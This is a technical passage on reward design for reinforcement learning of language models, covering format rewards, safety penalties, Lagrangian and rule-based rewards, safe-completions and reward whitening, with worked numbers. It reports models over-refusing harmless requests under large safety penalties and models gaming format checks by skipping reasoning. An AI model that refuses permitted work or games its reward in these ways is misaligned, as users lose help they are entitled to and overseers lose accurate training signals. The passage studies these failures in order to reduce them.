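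*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained base models and compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 to any answer that broke the required format. Many base models can't follow the format at first, so the penalty also fell on correct answers. If a wrong answer in the right format scores 0, as is usual, it scores one point more than a correct answer in the wrong format. With the penalty, the model optimized for the format, failed to learn to answer correctly and eventually collapsed. The paper recommends leaving the format flexible as long as a program can check the answers.

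Training still favors the right format after the format reward is dropped, because a verifier has to find the answer before it can check it. Suppose the verifier accepts only boxed answers, and that boxing and correctness are independent. The average reward is then the product of the two rates. With half the answers boxed and 2% correct, the gradient is 0.005 for boxing and 0.0098 for correctness. The gradient for boxing is therefore about half the one for correctness, whereas with a separate format reward it would be 13 times as large.

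Later work on vision-language models suggests that a separate format reward is often unnecessary but also often harmless. *TPRU* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow procedures and the order of events in images. Removing the format reward and training on accuracy alone lowered performance only marginally. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), nearly every answer had the right format early in training, while accuracy kept rising until close to the end. This is the order shown in the table of p(1 − p), and there was no sign that the early phase damaged the model.

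Saturation isn't always permanent. *OpenVLThinkerV2* (2026) tracked the average format score of a vision-language model under GRPO, GDPO and its own normalization method. GDPO scored highest at first but settled at a lower score.

The template's complexity may also matter. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained with a method called AHPO seemed to learn a complex template by concentrating on a narrow set of responses, and that it explored less once it had mastered the format. The paper's experiments therefore use a simpler template in the style of DeepSeek-R1. This explanation is an interpretation of training curves, not a direct test of the template's effect.

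### When a format check protects the reasoning

The strongest case for a format check comes from *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to decide which of two model answers is better. The judge first picks a few criteria and notes possible flaws, then rereads the answers with those in mind and gives a verdict. A malformed output scores −100, a well-formed output with the wrong verdict −10, and one with the right verdict 0. Without the format check, the judge skipped the analysis and wrote only the verdict, and its benchmark scores were lower.

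Such a large penalty dominates any group in which it occurs. Suppose a group has one malformed rollout that scores −100, one right verdict that scores 0, and two wrong verdicts that score −10 each. Their GRPO advantages are −1.72, 0.74, 0.49 and 0.49. GRPO therefore reinforces both wrong verdicts, and the right one leads them by only 0.25. If the malformed rollout had been a third wrong verdict, the right one would lead by 2.31. Jiao and colleagues chose the penalty so that the model would learn the format first. Once every rollout in a group is well formed, the penalty has no effect on that group.

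This result is compatible with what He and colleagues found, because the two format checks rewarded different behaviour. In *FrameThinker*, the easiest way to pass was to answer at once without looking at more of the video. In *Think Twice*, an output had to contain both stages of the analysis to pass. That check doesn't measure the quality of the analysis, but it does stop the model from skipping it.

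The judge's main task was also easier to learn. A guess between two answers is right about half the time, so the gradient from the correctness reward, p(1 − p), starts near its maximum of 0.25. Even while the model is learning the format, it produces plenty of right and wrong verdicts to compare. On a maths problem that the model solves 2% of the time, most groups contain no correct answer, and in those groups only the format reward affects the update.

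A format reward can also preserve variety. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on maths with several prompt templates, each asking for a different style of reasoning and each with its own format reward. Each reward was worth up to one point, with partial credit for each required tag that appeared exactly once. Without these rewards, the model ignored the templates' instructions, and training still collapsed prematurely.

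How often the model initially gets the format right matters as much as the design of the check. In *CLGRPO* (2025), small vision-language models never fully learned the format. Their format scores kept fluctuating below 100%, so training kept reinforcing some answers merely for being well formed, which biased and confused the models. In terms of the formula, p never got close enough to 1 for the pull to fade. *CLGRPO* therefore trains format in a separate stage.

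Yan and colleagues taught the format entirely through fine-tuning, on examples of reasoning in rounds with summaries, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. To find out what each stage had taught, they replaced the model's own summaries with ones written by another model. After fine-tuning alone, the replacement raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. Fine-tuning had mainly taught the model to write summaries in the right place, and the correctness reward had taught it to write summaries that helped it solve the problem.

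## Safety penalties that outweigh helpfulness

A model can earn a safety reward by refusing as easily as it can earn a format reward by using a tidy template. "I can't help with that" breaks no safety rule on any prompt, so a model that learns this one reply can get the full safety score everywhere. Helpfulness is harder to maximize because each prompt needs its own answer, and a better one nearly always exists. If the penalty for harm is also large, training can make the model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an OpenAI model that apologized and declined when a user asked about the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

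### The point at which refusing pays better

Suppose that a full answer earns 1 point for helpfulness and a refusal earns 0. A safety classifier flags the full answer with probability p, and a flagged answer loses c points. The full answer then earns 1 − pc on average, so refusing pays better when

p > 1/c

A polite refusal that includes an explanation may also be scored as somewhat helpful. The threshold is then g/c, where g is the gap in helpfulness between the full answer and the refusal, and replaces the 1.

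| Penalty c | Refusing earns more on average if p is above | GRPO favours the refusal if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |

The last column shows GRPO's thresholds for a group of one refusal and three full answers. They are higher because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation within each group. When p is small, most groups contain no flagged answer, and the refusal in those groups gets an advantage of −1.73. In the few groups with one flagged answer, that answer also gets about −1.73, whether the penalty was 10 or 100. PPO's whitening divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the thresholds in the middle column. Rare, large penalties should therefore cause more refusals with PPO, or with GRPO variants that skip the division, than with standard GRPO.

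A large safety penalty can still outweigh helpfulness in GRPO, even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, a group might contain a full answer worth 1, a partial answer worth 0.5, a refusal worth 0 and a flagged answer worth −9 (1 for helpfulness minus a penalty of 10). Their advantages are 0.70, 0.58, 0.45 and −1.73, so GRPO reinforces the refusal about two thirds as strongly as the full answer. If the flagged answer had been a second refusal, both refusals would have had an advantage of −0.90, so GRPO would have discouraged them.

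The probability p is the chance of a flag, not the chance of harm. The most accurate grader that Mu and colleagues tested was right 96.9% of the time about whether a reply contained disallowed content. If a third of its errors were false alarms, it would flag at least 1% of harmless replies. A penalty of 100 would then make refusing the better choice even on a prompt where no answer could do harm.

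### Seven fixed penalties and one that adapts

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested how much the size of the penalty matters. They started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and asked crowdworkers to rank its replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, R, and the harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies.

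The cost model also learned from labels marking each reply as safe or unsafe, and its training loss pushes the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Zero is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas it has no particular meaning in an ordinary reward model. A cost of −3 corresponds to a 95% probability that the reply is safe.

With a fixed penalty, the combined reward is R − νC, where ν is the stated weight on cost. Dai and colleagues trained with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each result with the model before this training on helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the adaptive method did. Because these results are win rates,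 they don't show whether a loss of helpfulness came from refusals or from vaguer answers. The usable range of 1 to 2 applies only to this pair of reward and cost models.

The adaptive method replaces ν with a multiplier, λ, that rises and falls with the measured harm. It uses a standard technique for optimization under a constraint, the Lagrangian method:

1. Set a limit on harm. The ideal limit would be a cost of at most zero for every reply, but reinforcement learning can't guarantee that. Dai and colleagues limit the average instead, requiring that average C + d ≤ 0, where d is a safety margin.
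2. Turn the limit into a penalty. The model maximizes average R − λ × (average C + d), where λ can't be negative. While λ stays the same, this is equivalent to a fixed weight.
3. Update λ along with the model, using a moving average of recent costs. The rule is ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ × (average C + d), where α sets the speed. If the average cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. If it is under the limit, λ falls.
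4. Divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that helpfulness gets a share of 1/(1 + λ) and cost gets λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the two count equally, and at λ = 4 the split is 20% to 80%. Without this step, a rising λ would also make every update larger.

In the first round of training, λ started at 1, with α at 0.01 and d at 0. An average cost of 2 would raise ln λ by 0.02, which brings λ to 1.02. If the cost stayed at 2, λ would double in about 25 updates and then grow faster, because λ itself appears in the update rule. λ settles above zero only when the average cost equals the limit. The value it settles at determines how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm, which developers using a fixed weight have to guess.

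Developers still choose d. Dai and colleagues raised it to 3 for the second and third rounds, which requires an average cost of −3 or lower. Over three rounds, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while human ratings of helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points. Each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful replies, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier.

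A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful replies. Nine replies with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, which meets the strictest limit Dai and colleagues used. Refusing a harmless request can have a very low cost, which makes room under the limit for a harmful reply elsewhere. The multiplier therefore controls how much weight safety gets overall, but not whether the model refuses the right prompts. Meta trained Llama 2 by switching between a safety score and a helpfulness score instead of adding them.

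### Fitting the penalty to the reward model

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI started from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added scores for explicit rules. A grader, itself a language model, estimates the probability that each of a list of statements is true of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". It also yields probabilities for five overall classes, from ideal to containing disallowed content. The total reward is

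R(total) = R(helpfulness) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is one of these probabilities and each w its weight. There are 18 of them for requests the model should answer, 20 for requests it should flatly refuse and 23 for sensitive ones, such as requests about self-harm, where it should decline with sympathy.

The weights come from a fit. For each of about 6,700 prompts, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of known rank, for example one good refusal, two refusals with faults and one reply with the disallowed content. They then chose the weights to minimize, over all pairs in which one reply should beat another,

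max(0, 1 + R(total) of the worse reply − R(total) of the better reply)

This loss is zero once the better reply leads by one point. If the helpfulness model gives 5 to instructions for a crime and 2 to a refusal, the rules have to favour the refusal by 4 points, 3 to close the gap and 1 for the lead. If another reward model gave 50 and 20, the rules would have to favour the refusal by 31 points, and the fit would produce larger weights. When a user asks something harmless, a helpful answer worth 5 already leads a refusal worth 2 by enough, so the rules don't need to add anything. The fit therefore matches the penalty to the spread of the reward model's scores, and the loss doesn't favour a penalty larger than the ranking requires.

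Another difference from a plain safety penalty is that the rules depend on the request. A refusal of a harmless request counts as a fault, so it doesn't collect a safety score by default. Researchers who did not know which model had written each reply judged the results for the largest models:

| Training reward | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
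| Helpfulness plus human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

These figures come from 70 requests that the model should refuse and 283 that it should answer.

Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights on a medium-sized model. They gave 1 point for an ideal reply, 1/3 for an acceptable one with style flaws, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. In a second run, they multiplied all of these by ten. Two column headings in the appendix's results table appear to be swapped, so the figures below use the order that matches the paper's text.

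| Training reward, medium-sized model | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Hand-set rules | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set rules, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety ratings plus fitted rules | 96.2% | 91.7% |

The tenfold increase in the weights made the model safer and lowered its score on harmless requests by 2.6 points, which is little more than one standard error of the difference. The six-point gap between the fitted weights and the tenfold weights is about three standard errors, so it is more likely to be real. But the two sets of weights differ in more than size, because fitting also changed how much each rule counts relative to the others.

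The tenfold increase probably had little effect because the hand-set rules also reward answering. Multiplying them by ten raises the penalty for disallowed content, but it also widens the gap between a good answer and a refusal on a harmless request, so both g and c in the threshold g/c grow. Raising the penalty tenfold while the reward for answering stays the same should do more damage, as the runs with ν at 10 and 100 in *Safe RLHF* suggest.

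### Other reasons a model refuses too much

The drop from 93.7% to 75.3% with human safety ratings did not come from a stated weight. The first version of that model was worse, refusing every harmless request in the test set because of the preference data. Mu and colleagues had asked annotators for varied replies but had not said how many should be refusals. Only a third of the data for harmless requests contained a refusal ranked as bad, and good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one across the safety data. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless request almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

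Mislabelled or lopsided data can produce the same behaviour as an oversized penalty, because it shrinks the reward gap between answering and refusing. If that gap is 0.1 points, a penalty of 10 makes refusing the better choice once the chance of a flag exceeds 1%. With a gap of 1 point, it would take a penalty of 100 to set the same threshold. Mu and colleagues fixed the data by replacing one bad reply to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. Lowering a penalty would have been the wrong fix, because the reward model's scores already favoured refusing.

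An inaccurate grader has a similar effect. Mu and colleagues measured how often the total reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one, with graders of four sizes:

| Grader | Errors on requests to refuse | Errors on requests to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Every grader made more mistakes on requests the model should answer than on requests it should refuse. Judging whether an answer is complete and correct is harder than recognizing a refusal. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, but the safety of their replies stayed about the same.

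The mix of training prompts also affects over-refusal. When Mu and colleagues raised the proportion of requests the models should refuse relative to those they should answer, the models became safer but refused more harmless requests. Raising the share of training prompts that concerned safety also made the models safer and over-refusal slightly more common. Neither change alters the reward weights, but a model trained mostly on dangerous requests is rarely corrected for refusing.

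Developers can separate these causes without a full training run by scoring a fixed set of refusals and good answers to harmless requests, with the helpfulness model alone and then with the complete reward. If the helpfulness model already scores refusals as highly as answers, the preference data is the likely cause. If it ranks the answers higher but the complete reward does not, the weights or the grader are at fault, and people can check the flagged answers to find out which. If the complete reward also ranks the answers higher and the trained model still refuses, the prompt mix is the next thing to change, though a test that compares only typical replies can also miss a large penalty for a rare flag.

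### Small penalties that add up

Several small deductions can have the effect of one large one. Suppose a full answer earns 1 point for helpfulness, and each of 20 checks, for tone, disclaimers, repetition and so on, deducts 1 point from 5% of full answers. A full answer then loses 1 point on average, which cancels the point for helpfulness, while a short stock reply passes every check. Each check looks harmless on its own, so a developer who reviews the weights one at a time won't find the problem.

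Stacking penalties can also give minor and serious faults the same score. In a simplified version of the instructions for OpenAI's annotators, the best refusal scores 7, each undesirable quality subtracts 1 point, and a reply with disallowed content scores 1. A refusal with six stylistic faults would then score the same as instructions for a crime. The rule-based reward prevents this because one of its five classes is reserved for disallowed content.

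Stacked penalties also occur outside safety. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) trains a model to write social media posts about news articles. The main reward multiplies each past Bluesky post's similarity to the new post by that past post's success and takes the highest product, so it lies roughly between 0 and 1. The system also penalizes posts that echo their source, lack diversity or repeat themselves. Three half-point deductions would exceed the highest main reward a post could earn, and the safest post would be a bland one that triggers none of them.

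In their pseudocode, a post that fails the quality check receives a penalty score instead of the main reward. If that score is fixed, adding more checks can't increase the penalty, but posts with one fault and posts with three get the same score, so training can't favor the better ones. If all the posts in a group fail, they get the same reward, and the system sets their advantages to zero.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

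OpenAI moved away from rewarding refusals as such with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that is the product of two scores, each between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h can be high because the reply does what the user asked, or because it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. A bare refusal has s = 1 but a low h, so its reward is low.

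A made-up example compares this with a deduction of 10 points. A user asks something that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and breaks the policy with probability p. A general answer has a helpfulness of 0.6 and breaks the policy with probability p/4. A bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1 and no risk of breaking the policy.

| Reply | Average reward with a deduction of 10 | Average reward with the product |
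|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 1 − 10p | 1 − p |
| General answer | 0.6 − 2.5p | 0.6 − 0.15p |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the deduction, the detailed answer is best up to a risk of about 5%, the general answer from there to 20%, and the refusal above 20%. With the product, the detailed answer is best up to about 47% and the general answer above that, so the refusal is never best.

Multiplying the rewards means that a severe violation removes only the helpfulness reward the reply would have earned, so in the same example the detailed answer still scores highest at a 40% risk of a violation. A developer who thinks one dangerous reply is worse than a hundred needless refusals can't express that in this formula, except by making the safety grader stricter. The formula depends on the grader recognizing danger reliably, so that p stays low for replies that should score highest.

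Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one with the new method. They graded four replies per model to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on the rest. Among its safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than one point, on a scale of 1 to 4, on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2.

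Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, against 87% for the other, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the new version was equally safe and scored half a point higher on helpfulness. But on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, it broke the policy slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues found that its violations were generally less severe.

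The comparison between the products, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, was larger but less controlled, because the two models differ in architecture, data and ability. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies in 90% of human ratings, against 85% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to the biological prompts, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, against 42.7% for o3.

Even the controlled pair doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying helpfulness by safety. The new method also changed the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning, teaching it to choose among a direct answer, a restricted one and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour so that replies were judged by how much they would help someone do harm, rather than by whether the user had asked for instructions. An experiment that kept both changes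 but replaced h × s with a weighted sum would show how much the formula contributes.

### After the safety score is full

A model can also lose helpfulness after its safety reward has stopped influencing it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to consider the harmful reading of a prompt in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. They reasoned that a model that has thought through the harmful reading can better tell it from a harmless one. On harmful prompts, which were half of the training prompts, the reward was the safety of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus the harmfulness of the reasoning, capped at 0.3. On harmless prompts, the reward averaged a reward model's score and a language model's judgement of whether the reply was a refusal.

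At first, each rollout's reward was the plain sum of its scores, and training used GRPO on groups of eight. The answers soon became almost perfectly safe, so the safety score hardly varied within a group. The harmfulness of the reasoning was the only part of the sum that still varied, and it determined most of the update. Capping it at 0.3 did not limit its influence, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. The reasoning became steadily more harmful on harmful prompts and then on harmless ones, and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

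Kim and Kumar attribute the damage to a shared KL budget. In their training, a single penalty on KL divergence from the starting model covers both harmful and harmless prompts, so making reasoning on harmful prompts more extreme leaves less room to improve answers to harmless ones. The training curves fit this account but don't test it. Runs with a weaker KL penalty, or with separate penalties for the two kinds of prompt, would test it. The reasoning learned on harmful prompts may also have carried over to harmless ones because the model uses the same parameters for both.

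They then skipped the rollouts whose answers already had the maximum safety score, so that the slower reward could catch up. The reasoning then became less harmful, even though its reward favored harmful reasoning. In the starting model, harmful reasoning usually led to harmful answers, so training on the remaining rollouts, whose answers were not fully safe, made both less harmful.

The version that worked computed separate advantages for the reasoning and answer tokens in each rollout. The reasoning advantage came from the harmfulness reward and the answer advantage from the safety reward, each calculated with its own group mean and standard deviation. Updates on harmful prompts used only rollouts whose answer advantage wasn't zero. Reasoning became moderately more harmful, and answers stayed safe.

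Kim and Kumar compared the models by measuring how often each withstood two kinds of attack and how often it answered harmless prompts that looked dangerous. They then combined the two rates into a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.910 |
| Answer safety only | 0.892 |
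| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger safety-trained model | 0.909 |

The summed reward beat training on answer safety alone, so its benefits outweighed any loss on harmless prompts by this measure. However, the measure is a quadratic mean, which is an odd choice for a trade-off because it favours models with uneven scores. A model that is always safe and answers 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.906, while one that manages 90% on both scores 0.9. The first three models each average the weights from four training runs, which reduces the effect of chance but makes it impossible to see how much the runs differed.

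## Whitening: rescaling rewards by their mean and variance

Developers rarely know in advance what unit a reward model will score in, so an early remedy for domination was to convert its scores to a standard unit. Whitening replaces a score r with its z-score,

z = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of some collection of scores. Over that collection, the whitened scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Developers have to choose which numbers to whiten and which collection supplies μ and σ, and many common combinations of the two do nothing about domination.

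### Before the sum or after it

A developer can whiten each component before adding them, the combined reward, or the advantages. Whitening the combined reward gives

(R − μ) / σ = (w₁/σ)r₁ + … + (wₙ/σ)rₙ − μ/σ

Every stated weight is multiplied by the same factor, so the components' effective weights stay the same. GRPO would return the same advantages as before. Whitening the advantages across a batch also leaves the effective weights unchanged, because it divides every advantage by the same number. In the four-rollout group, D would still get the strongest push upward.

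If the developer whitens each component first, the sum becomes

(w₁/σ₁)r₁ + … + (wₙ/σₙ)rₙ − a constant

Whitening divides each reward component by its own standard deviation σᵢ, which changes its weight from wᵢ to wᵢ/σᵢ. The developer could have set these weights by hand if σᵢ is fixed, but if the program recomputes σᵢ at every step, the weights change during training without anyone choosing their values.

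*Two is better than one* (2026) compared the two orders with rewards computed from a model's own answers. One reward comes from a vote among clusters of answers and lies between 0 and 1. The other measures the model's certainty, on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. Adding the two before normalizing lowered accuracy, and the certainty reward contributed roughly ten times as much to each token's gradient as the vote did.

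Whitening the combined reward can still change its weight relative to the KL penalty, the deduction for drifting from the starting model, if the penalty is applied after whitening. Lambert's example PPO code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and then whitens the advantages, so both are divided by the same number. His GRPO code normalizes the rewards and adds the KL penalty to the loss later, so a smaller σ gives the rewards more weight relative to the penalty.

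Otherwise, whitening the sum mainly sets the size of the training steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, may already do this in part, because it scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that in Atari agents with a single value output, Adam seemed to cancel much of the difference in scale between games.

### Whose mean and whose deviation

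*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes two practices in PPO code, which it calls reward normalization and reward whitening. Normalization uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated before training from the training set and the initial model. Whitening rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. A running average is a compromise between the two that follows changes in the scores with a delay.

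Some code whitens rewards only partly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces a function from OpenAI's 2019 code that can add the mean back after dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 4 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so this option turns them into 5 and 7.

For image generation, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps a separate running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. This removes differences between prompts, but it needs prompts that come up many times. If a language model sees each maths problem only once or twice, there is little data to average.

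### The four rollouts with a whitened reward model

Suppose a reward model's scores on a reference set of answers to many prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A developer uses these values to whiten the reward model's scores and leaves the verifier and format check rewards unchanged.

| Rollout | Verifier | Whitened reward model | Format | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
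| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.58 |

D fails both checks but still ties for first with B and C. GRPO pushes down only A, which is correct and well formatted. A's advantage was −1.52 before whitening and is now slightly lower. Both correct answers would beat both wrong ones only if the reference standard deviation were greater than 4.

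Whitening all three components would have worked better here. If half the reference answers pass the verifier and three quarters pass the format check, the sums for A, B, C and D become 0.58, 1.58, 0.58 and −0.73. B now leads and D drops to last place, but the correct A only ties with the wrong C. Most of the improvement comes from dividing the verifier's reward by its standard deviation of 0.5, which widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2.

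The reference standard deviation did not control the reward model's influence because it measures the spread of scores across many prompts, while GRPO uses only the spread within a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two reward models both have a standard deviation of 2 over the reference set. The first varies mostly among answers to the same prompt, and its typical standard deviation within a group is 1.8. The second varies mostly between prompts, and its standard deviation within a group is 0.6. Whitening divides both models' scores by 2, which reduces these to 0.9 and 0.3, so the first model's scores still have nine times the variance of the second's within a GRPO group.

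Reward models score some prompts higher than others for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) shows a summarization reward model that gave one empty summary 6.66 and another 3.14. Since both were empty, the difference presumably came from the posts they were supposed to summarize.

Verifiers have the same problem. At a 50% pass rate, the standard deviation is 0.5 whether the model solves every problem half the time or always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. In the second case, the verifier has no influence within any group, and dividing its rewards by a number computed over the whole set cannot change that.

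### From centring to whitening

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers shifted the reward model's scores by a constant so that answers written by human labelers scored 0 on average.

This centres the scores without rescaling them, so it doesn't change which component dominates. A positive score then marks an answer better than the average labeler's, which is useful for rules that depend on a particular level, such as a threshold. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) centres each prompt separately by subtracting the score of a reference answer to that prompt, then passes the result through a curve that flattens high scores. Without the curve, GRPO would cancel the subtraction.

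Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) went on to rescale as well. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1, and combined them by selection:

1. If the prompt was one that Meta had tagged as likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score.
2. The logit function, ln(x/(1 − x)), undid the squeezing into the range from 0 to 1. This restores differences near the ends of the range. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are only 0.009 apart, but their logits, 4.6 and 6.9, differ by 2.3.
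3. Whitening then standardized the logits, and the KL penalty came off the result.

Meta said it whitened the logits to increase stability and balance the reward properly with the KL penalty. If the logits had a standard deviation of 3, whitening them would have affected that balance as much as tripling the penalty's coefficient, which was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Whitening therefore lets developers keep the same coefficient when they switch to a new version of the reward model, and Meta trained several versions. Meta's report gives no figures for how much whitening helped.

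Selection gives each answer either a safety score or a helpfulness score, so neither can outweigh the other in a sum. But an answer flagged as unsafe can still beat a safe but useless one. The threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers on Meta's test set, and 89% of the answers it caught were unsafe. A flagged answer keeps its safety score, which can be as high as 0.15, or −1.7 as a logit, while an answer that passes the threshold but has a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9. Whitening can't reverse this because it never changes the order of scores. The shared σ also means that if safety logits varied four times as widely as helpfulness logits, prompts scored for safety would have about four times as much influence on training.

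### The evidence that whitening stabilizes training

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested common PPO tricks on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. In plain PPO, the reward kept rising, but evaluations by people and GPT-4 showed no matching improvement. The answers grew longer and more uniform, and the distribution of their reward scores shifted and developed a long tail.

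The researchers first divided the rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling sum, but this did not change the course of training. They then whitened the rewards and clipped them to a narrow band, which steadied training. With a band of ±0.3, however, the same warning signs still rose slowly, so they expected a longer run to collapse. Clipping advantages tightly had a similar effect. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on the model's entropy gave lasting stability.

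Clipping probably accounted for most of the effect in these runs. If the whitened scores were normally distributed, clipping them to ±0.3 would set about 76% of them to either −0.3 or 0.3, which is a much bigger change than rescaling. The recommended recipe, PPO-max, whitens rewards with the mean and variance of past rewards, clips them and then adds the KL penalty. Training with PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps, but several other changes contributed to that.

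*Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* tests the effect of whitening the advantages alone. Over four random seeds, whitening raised PPO's score on IMDB, a set of film reviews, from 0.77 to 0.89. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, the score went from 6.06 to 5.94, which may be noise, as the reported uncertainties were 0.02 and 0.08. So even with a single reward, whitening the advantages can help optimization a good deal on one task and not help on another.

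### Statistics that move during training

A fixed σ goes out of date as the model changes. In GRPO, a shift in the average score has no effect because constants cancel, but a change in spread still matters. If a reward model's standard deviation within groups grows from 1 to 3 while the divisor stays at 2, the variance it contributes to the sum grows ninefold, and one reward can again dominate the others.

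With fixed statistics, the same answer earns the same reward at step 10 and at step 1,000. For this reason, *Dream2Reward* (2026), which trains robots to handle objects, standardizes its rewards with constants for each task.

Moving statistics create a difficulty for PPO's value function, which has to predict rewards whose unit keeps changing. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, solved this for game-playing agents. Their method, PopArt, tracks a running mean and standard deviation of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on the whitened values. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 2 and the network predicts a reward of 6, so its whitened output is 3. If the statistics then change to μ = 1 and σ = 4, an output of 3 would suddenly stand for 13. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights and bias of the network's last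 layer at the same moment,

w(new) = σw / σ(new)  and  b(new) = (σb + μ − μ(new)) / σ(new)

so that the output becomes 1.25, which still stands for 6.

PopArt keeps the predictions consistent, but the weights wᵢ/σᵢ can still change when a developer whitens components separately. For a component that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation over a batch is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so whitening widens the gap between pass and fail to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table also gives the gradient on the pass rate, using the model with one parameter per reward from the discussion of format checks.

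| Pass rate | Gap between pass and fail after whitening | Gradient without whitening | Gradient with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

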